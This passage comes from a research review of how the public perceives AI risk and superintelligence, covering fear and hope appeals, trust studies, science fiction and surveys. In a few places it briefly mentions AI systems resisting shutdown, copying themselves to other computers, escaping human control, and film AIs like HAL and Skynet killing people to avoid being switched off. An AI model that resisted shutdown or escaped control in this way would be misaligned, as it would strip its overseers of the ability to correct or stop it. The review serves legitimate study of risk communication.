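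In Study 2a, competence rose from 2.08 for the unintelligent AI to 4.01 for the intelligent one, and motivation rose from 2.77 to 4.03. People expected an AI that was better at reaching any goal to care more about fairness and harm. They made the same inference about Tom, so it is not limited to machines. Motivation also mattered more for trust in Study 3, where people who expected motivation to rise more also expected the AI or Tom to become more trustworthy and less dangerous. This link is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary motivation.

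### Trust and danger

People can trust an AI more and fear it more at the same time. In Pilot A, people who read that AI would far exceed human intelligence trusted it more (3.80 against 3.26) but also saw it as more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes an AI more capable of doing harm but also makes people think it is less likely to want to. Either effect could be stronger, which would explain why the results for danger vary so much.

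The AI's starting level of intelligence probably matters too. Studies 1a to 2b compared a brilliant AI with a very unintelligent one, which people already considered fairly dangerous (about 4.4 to 4.6), perhaps because it might make serious mistakes. Greater intelligence would replace that worry with a new one. Pilots C and D started with an AI about as intelligent as the chatbots of the time, and people considered it less dangerous (about 4.0). When it became superintelligent, perceived danger rose by more than 0.8 points in both pilots. Study 3 doesn't quite fit this pattern, because its AI also started with very low intelligence, yet people expected it to become more dangerous. But they were rating the change itself, which may have drawn their attention to the AI's new powers.

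People who hear about superintelligence today are likely to compare it to current chatbots, so Pilots C and D are probably the best guide. They offer the least support for the worry that describing AI as intelligent reassures people. In Pilot C, perceived morality rose by only 0.24 points. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trust across all their studies, but their supplement shows that trust fell slightly in Pilot C. Pilot B had the largest fall in perceived danger but is the least relevant to superintelligence, because its intelligent AI had also helped to fight a disease, which might be enough on its own to make people trust it.

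### From invented assistants to superintelligence

Corion does sums and looks things up, and the most independent thing it does is read about the wind. If that is enough to make AI in general seem slightly more harmful, describing a system that copies itself to other computers or resists a shutdown might have a much larger effect. But readers may already assume that a superintelligence acts on its own, in which case saying so would add little. There is slight evidence for this in Pilots C and D, where the superintelligent chatbot and the superintelligent "autonomous agent" ended up with similar danger ratings (4.89 and 4.81, respectively). The participants and some of the wording differed between the pilots, so this is not a proper test of autonomy.

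Claims that an AI has feelings are likely to increase sympathy for it, but their effect on fear may depend on what else the audience learns. A headline about an AI that suffers resembles Experiment 2, because it leaves readers to guess how independent the system is. An article that also explains what the system cannot do without human permission is closer to Experiments 3 and 4, where describing the AI as having feelings did not clearly increase fear.

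Readers may not believe a claim that an AI has feelings. Corion was fictional, so participants could accept its feelings as part of the story. Banks and Li told half of their participants that Jackie, a real companion chatbot, had a "deep mind and emotion", and told the other half that it had neither. After chatting with Jackie for 15 minutes, participants across both groups rated its capacity for experience at 2.29 out of 7 on average, about the same as they had earlier rated AI in general.

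When a depiction stresses only a system's intelligence, the audience has to guess its goals. In Study 2a, people still assumed good goals after the researchers carefully defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so that explanation is probably not enough to convey the orthogonality thesis. Definitions that mention wisdom, such as Bostrom's, may strengthen the assumption of good character. Intelligence may also affect how people think an AI deserves to be treated. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public gave intelligence more weight than AI researchers did as a reason for moral consideration.

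## Fear, hope and curiosity

The articles about catastrophe in Hou and colleagues' experiment made readers more negative about AI's effect on society. The articles may have done this by giving readers reasons to worry or just by frightening them. The difference matters to a writer, who can present the same facts about superintelligence as a warning, as a problem people are working on, or as a puzzle. Researchers know a good deal about warnings, mostly from health campaigns, and much less about the other two framings.

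### How a fear appeal works

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by stressing a danger, as a poster does when it shows a diseased lung and advises smokers to quit. A hope appeal stresses that people can reduce the danger. The standard account of fear appeals is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. As *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes the model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they have little reason to act.

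If the threat seems large, people then consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker, for example, may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also sure that they can't quit.

People who believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out try to control the danger. They quit smoking, get vaccinated or, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, look for more information. People who doubt the remedy are just as frightened but see nothing useful to do, so they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message. For example, a driver might get rid of their fear by deciding that they can text safely, even though the danger remains.

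Superintelligence is an awkward subject for a fear appeal. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be, but it may seem remote. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories about identifiable victims raise concern more than statistics do, but a writer has no actual victims to describe. The remedies are mostly laws and treaties, which no reader can bring about alone. To act, a reader has to believe that regulation would work and that a letter to a representative would make it more likely. If Witte's model is right, an article that describes the end of humanity and offers no remedy should lead many readers to dismiss the threat.

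### Evidence from health campaigns

The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments that compared people who saw more frightening content with people who saw less. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked more closely at the information that messages give about the remedy.

| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
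|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 248 | 158 |
| Participants | 27,372 | 19,736 |
| Outcomes | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | Intentions, behaviour |
| Average effect (d) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Effect if the message vouches for the remedy | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Effect if it does not | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Effect for environmental and social topics | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Both averages lie between a small and a medium effect. They agree closely but are not independent, because the later analysis includes more than half of the samples from the earlier one.

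In both analyses, messages were more persuasive when they included reassurance about the recommended action. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any statement that the action works or that people can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two and found that only statements that the action works made a difference. The effect was 0.29 with a statement that people were capable of the action and 0.31 without one. For AI, this would suggest explaining why a safety law would work before explaining how easy it is to write to a politician. However, only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis varied the two kinds of statement separately, so the result rests mainly on comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

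The model's most worrying prediction, that fear without a remedy backfires, did not hold on average. Messages with no reassurance still had a positive effect, and so did messages that cast doubt on whether the remedy works (0.23). Some individual experiments appear to show a backfire. In one on bulimia, a frightening message did worse than the comparison message when it described getting help as difficult (−0.60) and much better when it described getting help as easy (1.40), but each figure comes from only 22 people. An older review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), concluded that strong fear appeals increase both useful action and defensive avoidance, so the average effect can be positive even when some readers turn away.

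More fear does not necessarily persuade more people. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared moderate and high levels of fear within the same study, using 21 samples, and found a difference close to zero (−0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). They also found larger effects for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than for repeated ones, such as exercising (0.21), and signing a petition about AI would be a one-time action.

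The evidence that fear appeals change opinions and intentions is fairly strong for health but much weaker for a danger like superintelligence. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. For environmental and social topics, which resemble AI more because the remedy usually depends on many people, the average effect was 0.06, based on 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues' estimate for such topics was higher, but its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45.

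It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to fear. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. A frightening message usually contains information too, and may arouse anger or disgust. Researchers still disagree about the technique, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who believe it works only in rare cases. They argue in part that few studies measure what people go on to do.

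### Three articles about existential risk

Johanna Roniger tested fear and hope appeals about existential risk from AI in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into four groups of about 300. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if criminals or governments misused them or if they escaped human control. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

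Afterwards, participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), reported the emotions they felt while reading, and answered questions about policy and their own plans. Roniger then examined which emotions and beliefs accounted for the differences between groups.

| Outcome | Differences between groups | Feelings and beliefs that played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article | Fear raised it; the fear article's lower credibility held it back |
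| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three articles than in the control group; no significant difference between the articles | Fear, belief that regulation would work, and credibility raised it |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fear article | Fear raised it and hope lowered it |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks in the next six months | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles than in the control group | Both fear and hope raised them |

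The fear article shifted ratings at both ends of the risk scale. Nine percent of its readers (roughly 27 people) rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group (about six). A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. The share of readers who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the share in the control group.

These results show little sign of the denial that Witte's model predicts. People who control their fear by playing down a danger should rate it as smaller and plan to avoid the subject, but readers of the fear article did the opposite on average. The only possible sign of denial is that they found their article less credible than readers of the other articles found theirs, since rejecting a message is one way to control fear. But they may just have noticed that the article was one-sided.

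The hope article produced the highest average support for regulation, although its lead over the other two could be due to chance. If the lead is real, feelings of hope do not seem to explain it. Readers of the hope article were more inclined to believe that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about remedies, so a hope appeal may persuade people through what it tells them about solutions, even if it does not make them feel better. Fear was also associated with more support for regulation, so the fear and hope articles may have produced similar levels of support in different ways.

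The two routes lead apart on the question of a pause. Someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety may see less need to stop, while someone who has read only about the danger may want to stop until there is a solution. A campaign for a pause and a campaign for a regulator could therefore need different messages. Alarm is also not enough to create support for a regulator. Republicans in the study saw a higher risk than other participants but were less in favour of regulation, perhaps because they had less faith in a federal agency. (In Politico's 2026 poll, by contrast, Trump voters saw somewhat less risk than Harris voters did.)

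Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution. The study was a first attempt at this kind of research, written in one summer. Roniger says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which made it hard to choose among statistical analyses. When researchers test many outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance.

Another weakness is that each emotion had only one article. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but the hope article had to include facts about solutions that the fear article left out. A more credible fear article might have raised support for regulation more than the hope article did. Asking people what they felt only partly separates emotion from content. Someone who already worried about AI would probably report more fear and support more regulation whichever article they read, and nobody answered the questions before reading.

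The control group read nothing, so demand effects may explain some of the gap between it and the other groups. These effects are less of a problem for comparisons between articles.

### Fear and trust in two German experiments

Silva Luna and colleagues studied how framing AI in terms of progress or risk affects trust in it as a source of scientific information. Their experiments had more participants per group than many on this subject, but they were about a medical chatbot, jobs and a science chatbot, not superintelligence.

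In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each version of the article stressed either the benefits or the uncertainty, possible harm and problem of accountability, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. Participants then reported how much fear, hope, frustration and fascination they felt, and rated the chatbot.

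The table shows differences in average trust, on a seven-point scale, from the risk article with neither description. The figures are sums of the published coefficients for people with average experience of AI. For example, the figure for the progress article with the human-like description is 0.43 + 0.28 − 0.40 = 0.31.

| | Neither description | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
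| Risk article | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress article | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

The 0.43-point increase in trust that Silva Luna and colleagues report for progress framing applies only when the article contained neither reassuring description of the chatbot. The gap between the progress and risk articles was 0.03 points with the warm description and −0.05 with the precise one. Averaged over all three conditions, it was about 0.14 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. People who read about risks without either description trusted the chatbot less than the other five groups did.

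The researchers had predicted the reverse, that the descriptions would help most alongside good news. They suggest that good news may make reassurance redundant. Neither fear nor hope explained the framing's effect on trust, so the risk article apparently did not lower trust by frightening people.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and immediately reported their emotions. They then used a chatbot, either the friendly Kai or the terse InfoBot, to learn about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article version had no significant overall effect on trust in the chatbot (0.11 points, p = .33). However, people who had read the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. This indirect link was 0.054 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.04 standard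 deviations. There was again no such link through hope.

Kai's human-like design made people feel a stronger personal connection, by 0.54 points on what Silva Luna and colleagues describe as a five-point scale. But trust in Kai did not differ significantly from trust in InfoBot (−0.15, p = .19).

The researchers varied the article and not the fear directly, so the link between fear and trust is a correlation, as in Roniger's analysis. Neither experiment included a neutral article, so it is unclear which version changed people's fear. Fear may have a greater effect when the subject is extinction than when it is jobs or medical advice.

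People who knew more about AI, used it more and liked it more gave better ratings throughout, but there was no evidence that their experience made them less sensitive to how an article framed AI.

Before collecting data, the researchers committed to excluding anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, a common sign of inattention. That rule would have removed 73.5 percent of participants in the first experiment and 75.7 percent in the second, so they raised the threshold to five or more blocks. After this and other checks, 95 percent of participants remained in the first experiment and 83 percent in the second. The researchers changed the rule after recruiting for the first experiment but before analysing either one, so they could not have picked the rule that gave the best results.

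The original rule was probably too strict. Fear, hope and credibility had only three questions each, and someone who feels no fear would honestly give the same answer to all three fear questions. But the looser rule may have let in some people who clicked through without reading. Their answers would mostly add noise, which makes real effects look smaller.

### Fear of a technological singularity

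The technological singularity, a concept closely related to superintelligence, is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans on Prolific how much they feared the singularity and what they thought of AI in general. People who feared it more tended to have less favourable attitudes to AI (r = −0.30). General feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, were more strongly correlated with attitudes to AI (r = 0.57).

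A correlation of −0.30 is modest, and many people evidently both feared the singularity and liked AI. Average fear was 3.38 on a five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint, while attitudes to AI averaged 4.79 on what is effectively a seven-point scale, on the favourable side of the midpoint. Polls and metaphors about AI show a similar mixture of unease and warmth.

The survey can't show whether fear of the singularity makes people dislike AI or whether people who dislike AI expect the worst from it. The fear questions also mix emotion with belief, for instance by asking whether people are concerned that AI will become uncontrollable. In the researchers' statistical model, greater fear even goes with more positive attitudes to AI after controlling for general feelings. But fear and general feelings are so strongly correlated (−0.58) that this reversal is more likely to be a by-product of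 separating them than a sign that fear makes people like AI, so the simple correlations are a better guide.

A larger survey of 1,206 US adults also found links between emotions and opinions that are hard to interpret as cause and effect. In *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues report that people who saw more about AI in the media supported it more, particularly if they felt more anger and less hope about it. The news may have softened critics' views, or critics whose views were already softening may have read more of it.

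### Curiosity

A depiction of superintelligence may make people curious rather than frightened or hopeful. No experiment appears to have made people curious about, awed by or interested in advanced AI and then measured the effect on their opinions or behaviour. The closest studies either leave out curiosity or concern another subject. For example, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how news about AI affected trust in a representative panel of 1,491 Americans. The experiments reported in PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* dealt with awe at pictures. All participants saw images made by AI, and half believed that a human artist had made them.

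Research on interest in science in general gives some idea of what an experiment on curiosity would involve. The University of Rochester's *Does awe lead to greater interest in science* describes four studies in which the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres used videos to inspire awe. McPhetres argues that awe makes people aware of gaps in their knowledge, which makes them more interested in science. After an awe-inspiring video, 68 percent of participants chose a free ticket to a science museum over one to an art museum. This is evidence that awe affected their choice only if people who had not seen such a video chose the science museum less often.

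Awe at the night sky may also work differently from awe at a machine that could outthink everyone. Unlike the stars, a superintelligence might threaten the person contemplating it, so awe at it could easily turn into fear.

The fascination scores in Silva Luna's experiments are a possible substitute for a measure of curiosity. They can show whether an article about AI held people's interest, and whether a progress or a risk version did so better. The researchers treated fascination as an exploratory measure and published those analyses with their data instead of in the paper. But fascination is not the same as curiosity. A person can be fascinated by a disaster without wanting to read more about it, or find a story about AI absorbing and feel that it has answered all their questions. Neither version of the articles was designed to fascinate, so a link between fascination and trust might only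 mean that people who like AI enjoy reading about it.

Roniger measured plans to seek information, which are closer to what a curious person does. These plans can show that an article did not drive people away from the subject, but not why they want to read on. In Witte's model, seeking information is one way frightened people control a danger. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally increased information seeking. Roniger's participants were likewise more inclined to read and talk about the risks if they had felt strong emotions of either kind. A worried person may search for "how to stay safe from AI" and a curious one for "how would a superintelligence think", but both would report that they plan to seek information.

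People's motives for reading about superintelligence could affect what they learn. Someone looking for reassurance may stop at the first article that provides it, while someone who wants to understand the problem may keep going even when the answers are unpleasant. But fear could also give people a reason to persist with a difficult text.

Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts about superintelligence. One group's text would begin with an open question, such as why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and the other's would begin with a warning. Participants would rate their curiosity and fear separately. PsyPost's *A key psychological factor helps explain how planetarium films boost interest* describes a study in which visitors rated several emotions this way. Participants could then leave or open further articles, some reassuring and some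 explanatory. Comparing both groups with a control group that read only the facts would show whether the question had made people more curious or the warning had made them less so.

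## Familiar and unfamiliar scenarios

A question about superintelligence at the start of a text is unlikely to make people curious if they think they already know the answer. Their existing knowledge could also affect how frightening or believable they find a warning. A writer might worry that superintelligence is too strange for an audience to take seriously, or that films have made it too familiar. Both worries can be justified, because people can be familiar with a scenario in different ways.

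Lay audiences can know a danger from experience. Flood survivors know what water does to a house, but nobody has lived through a takeover by a superintelligence, and the closest most people have come is news about misbehaving AI agents. Audiences can also know a plot from fiction, such as a computer turning on its crew. Or they can know an argument from earlier reading or conversation, for instance that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Someone can know every *Terminator* film without having come across that argument, or vice versa.

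Using a chatbot gives people experience of AI but not of the danger, and it is unclear how that experience affects their opinions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Novozhilova and colleagues in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and research by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

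### Dread and the availability heuristic

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate hazards ranging from nuclear power to skiing. Participants judged how new each hazard was, how well science understood it, how far people could control it and how many it might kill at once. Many of these ratings were correlated, and Slovic summarised them as two dimensions. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on the unknown dimension if it seems new, invisible and poorly understood.

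The evidence that dread makes risks seem worse is stronger than the evidence that unfamiliarity does, though people often summarise this research as showing both. According to *Apocalypse now or later* (2024), a study of how Italians perceived the risk of nuclear war, dread was the main predictor of how risky people judged a hazard overall. It also reports that Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, in 2016, nearly 40 years after the early surveys.

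Superintelligence would probably score high on both. It does not exist yet, experts disagree about how it would behave, and the outcome people fear is uncontrollable and could kill everyone. Yet it came thirteenth out of 16 concerns about AI in Clearer Thinking's survey, far behind scams, which suggests that dread alone does not decide what people worry about.

The availability heuristic may help explain this. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous, although the odds have hardly changed. Events that are easy to imagine also tend to seem more likely. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, a paper on how people feel about others' future troubles, notes that events closer in time are easier to picture in concrete detail and that a vaguer picture weakens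 the emotional connection.

Dread and availability can therefore have opposite effects on how people judge a risk. Superintelligence seems worse because it is strange and uncontrollable, but its strangeness also makes it hard to picture, so it seems less likely. Scams are far less dreadful, but most people have a scam message on their phone and can picture the next one. A film might make an AI takeover easy to picture too, but less dreadful, because the audience has already watched one as entertainment.

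### Likelihood and risk in 71 scenarios

If people judge likelihood and seriousness separately, they may expect a development without thinking it dangerous. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, about 71 possible developments in AI. These ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen developments for likelihood within ten years, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

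| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public thus expected less from AI than the experts did and saw more risk in it. Members of the public who thought the developments more likely also tended to think them riskier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so one judgement accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation may come from the random selection of scenarios, since a person who happened to receive several plausible and alarming ones would score high on both. Risk and overall value were much more strongly correlated, at −0.75.

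Brauner and colleagues conclude that the experts' expectations were unrelated to how risky they thought AI was. The correlation of 0.14 was not significant, but with so few experts the true value could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.32, so it may be no different from the public's. These correlations are also calculated across people rather than scenarios, so they do not show whether the developments people considered most likely were also the ones they considered most dangerous.

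The public generally rated the scenarios as less likely than the experts did, but it gave higher ratings to "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans". This might be due to the availability heuristic, as films have made both easy to imagine. Another possible explanation is that the public's average ratings varied much less across scenarios than the experts' did. If the experts thought the destruction of humanity very unlikely, the public's rating would have been higher simply because its ratings stayed closer to the middle.

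### Eight stories about AI

A British survey from before ChatGPT, reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), asked people which stories about AI they knew. It drew on *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, in which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs. For example, they paired the hope that AI will free people from work with the fear that it will make them redundant. Of the survey's 1,078 respondents, those who had heard of AI saw all eight hopes and fears, each written as a sentence. The researchers weighted the results to represent the British population.

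Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation. They also rated how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true, both on 10-point scales. The table counts only ratings in the three points at the end of each scale.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
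| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Revolutionise medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

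The ideas that more people had heard of also tended to be the ones that more people expected to come true (a correlation of about 0.82 across the eight rows). Concern about an idea was almost uncorrelated with having heard of it (0.03). For instance, 51 percent were concerned that people would come to prefer AI's company, although only 20 percent had heard the idea.

Familiarity goes with perceived likelihood and not with dread, as the availability heuristic would predict. But eight sentences are very few, and people may have heard more about some developments because those really were more likely. Cave and colleagues point out that several of the less familiar ideas were also extreme. Living forever is a much bolder prediction than an easier daily life. The survey also does not isolate the effect of fiction, because respondents could have heard the ideas in the news or from friends.

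The sentence about powerful computers is the closest to superintelligence, but it is milder than most film plots because it doesn't mention anyone being harmed. Even so, only 7 percent found it exciting. Respondents also felt powerless, and 62 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. Lack of control is part of dread, so feeling powerless may add to people's fear, but it could equally persuade them that worrying is pointless.

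### Killer robots and science fiction fans

People who work on military AI often suspect that films have shaped the public's view of it. An article from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Scharre wondered whether people would fear these weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of scaremongering.

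The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in 2018 and described the results on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Some questions used the term "killer robots". A random half answered the film questions first, which should have brought the films to mind before they gave their opinion of the weapons.

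Neither the term nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots". Carpenter concluded that people are scared of the weapons themselves rather than the label.

However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. This order effect is better evidence that films influenced their views than the link with viewing, because the question order was random. But it appeared only among the keenest fans, who were a small part of a sample of 1,000, so it needs to be replicated.

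Young and Carpenter's experiment supports the claim that reminding most people of killer robot films has little immediate effect. Their inference that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population is broader than this result supports. A reminder, like a single picture of a menacing robot, may add almost nothing to what people already know.

The panel survey by Brewer and colleagues covers a longer period and asked about AI in general. In the autumn of 2020, researchers went back to 1,205 of the 1,936 people from Bingaman's picture experiment that March. How often people watched science fiction did not by itself predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen, but it did in combination with other habits. The figures below are the statistical model's predictions for support in the autumn, on the experiment's scale from 0 to 4.

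| | Do not watch science fiction | Watch it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talk about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often discussed technology with friends or family became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues had predicted only the first pattern. News about AI was mostly positive in 2020, which they suggest made the friendly machines of science fiction seem plausible and the murderous ones exaggerated. They speculate that conversation had the opposite effect because frightening films give people more to talk about.

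The gaps in the table look large because they compare extremes that few people are likely to combine. These patterns and a third combination, of news and conversation, together explained less than one additional percent of the variation in support. If the explanation about news is right, the pattern may have reversed since 2020, because coverage of rogue AI agents would now make the murderous machines seem plausible.

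No later study appears to have tested how science fiction affects opinions about superintelligence itself.

### Does a film make a warning easier to grasp or to dismiss?

*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) summarises several film plots that closely resemble the arguments about superintelligence. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it, because that would jeopardise its mission. In the *Terminator* series, Skynet attacks humanity after its creators try to deactivate it. A reader who remembers HAL refusing to open the pod bay doors may need only a sentence to understand instrumental convergence, which otherwise takes a paragraph to explain.

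But the films add things the argument does not need. Skynet becomes self-aware, and a sequel to *2001* explains HAL's behaviour as the equivalent of a paranoid breakdown. The humans also need machines to survive. A reprogrammed Terminator protects the boy who will lead the resistance, HAL helps a later crew escape an explosion, and the humans in the *Matrix* films eventually ally with the machines that enslaved them. A reader who connects a warning with these stories may think it depends on a machine that resents humans and reject it as absurd, or may accept it but expect a hero to save humanity.

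Brewer and colleagues' survey suggests that many people think of science fiction and the dangers of AI separately. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11 percent mentioned science fiction and 13 percent mentioned a danger such as surveillance, job losses or the end of the world, but only about 1 percent mentioned both. People who mentioned a danger supported developing AI less than others did (by 0.26 points), while those who mentioned science fiction did not differ significantly (0.03 points). Many answers were only a word or two long, so someone who wrote "Terminator" may have meant it as a warning, but if so, the worry did not noticeably reduce their support for developing AI.

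The students in Obozintsev's study likewise mentioned threatening computers and killer robots in their own words. In an experiment with articles about AI, neither the social progress frame nor the Pandora's box frame changed their opinions, though an article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions. Frightening films can apparently be part of how people picture AI without determining what they think should happen to it.

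None of this evidence shows how readers respond when a warning refers to a film. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same explanation of why an AI might resist being switched off, but comparing the AI to HAL in only one version. They would need to ask separately whether readers understood the explanation and whether they believed it. The comparison could easily improve understanding while reducing belief, and a single question about concern would not reveal either effect.

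### One victim or many

Writers can make a danger easier to imagine without using film plots by describing what it would do to a particular person. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the effect of vividness, or how easily people can picture an event. They recruited 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific and used short stories about AI risks, including facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the harm. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone similar.

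Concern about AI rose after every story, though demand effects could explain some of the rise. Concern was 0.06 points higher after the stories about one victim than after the statistical ones (p = .016), a small difference that is probably real.

Participants also rated how vivid the stories were. The post reports that they found the stories about one victim more vivid. One of its graph captions gives the opposite result, but the caption is almost certainly wrong. The analysis coded one victim as 1 and statistics as 2, and found an effect through vividness of −0.04, so replacing the victim with statistics lowered concern by way of vividness. If participants had found the statistics more vivid, this result would mean that vividness made them less concerned, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion. The effect through vividness is about two-thirds of the total effect, but it depends on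 participants' own ratings, and a story that worried someone for another reason may also have seemed vivid to them.

These stories were about present-day harms or misuse by people, and most came from news reports. The most persuasive one described a hypothetical victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, which suggests that a hypothetical victim can be as effective as an actual one. That is encouraging for writers on superintelligence, but a nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon. A story about superintelligence also has to explain how the machine came to kill anyone.

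One reader of the post objected that stories about existential risk from AI seem to backfire when they become too specific. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that used AI to write personalised simulations of how problems with science funding or satellites would affect each participant's life. Participants felt closer to these risks than people who read an expert's description, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the researchers also note that specific details give people more to dispute, which lends the objection some support. A story in which an AI takes over through a particular company's data centre is easier to picture than "loss of control", but a reader who knows how data centres work can find a flaw in it.

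Participants also resisted more when they already had opinions. In the science funding experiment, 13.7 percent of participants mentioned their earlier views in their comments, compared with 6.5 percent in the satellite experiment. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Until recently, superintelligence was closer to satellites, but continued news coverage is making it more like science funding.

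### People who already know the argument

The best evidence on familiarity with the argument itself comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience also asked questions.

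*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. Respondents chose from ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents chose the same range both times.

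After the event, respondents also reported how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
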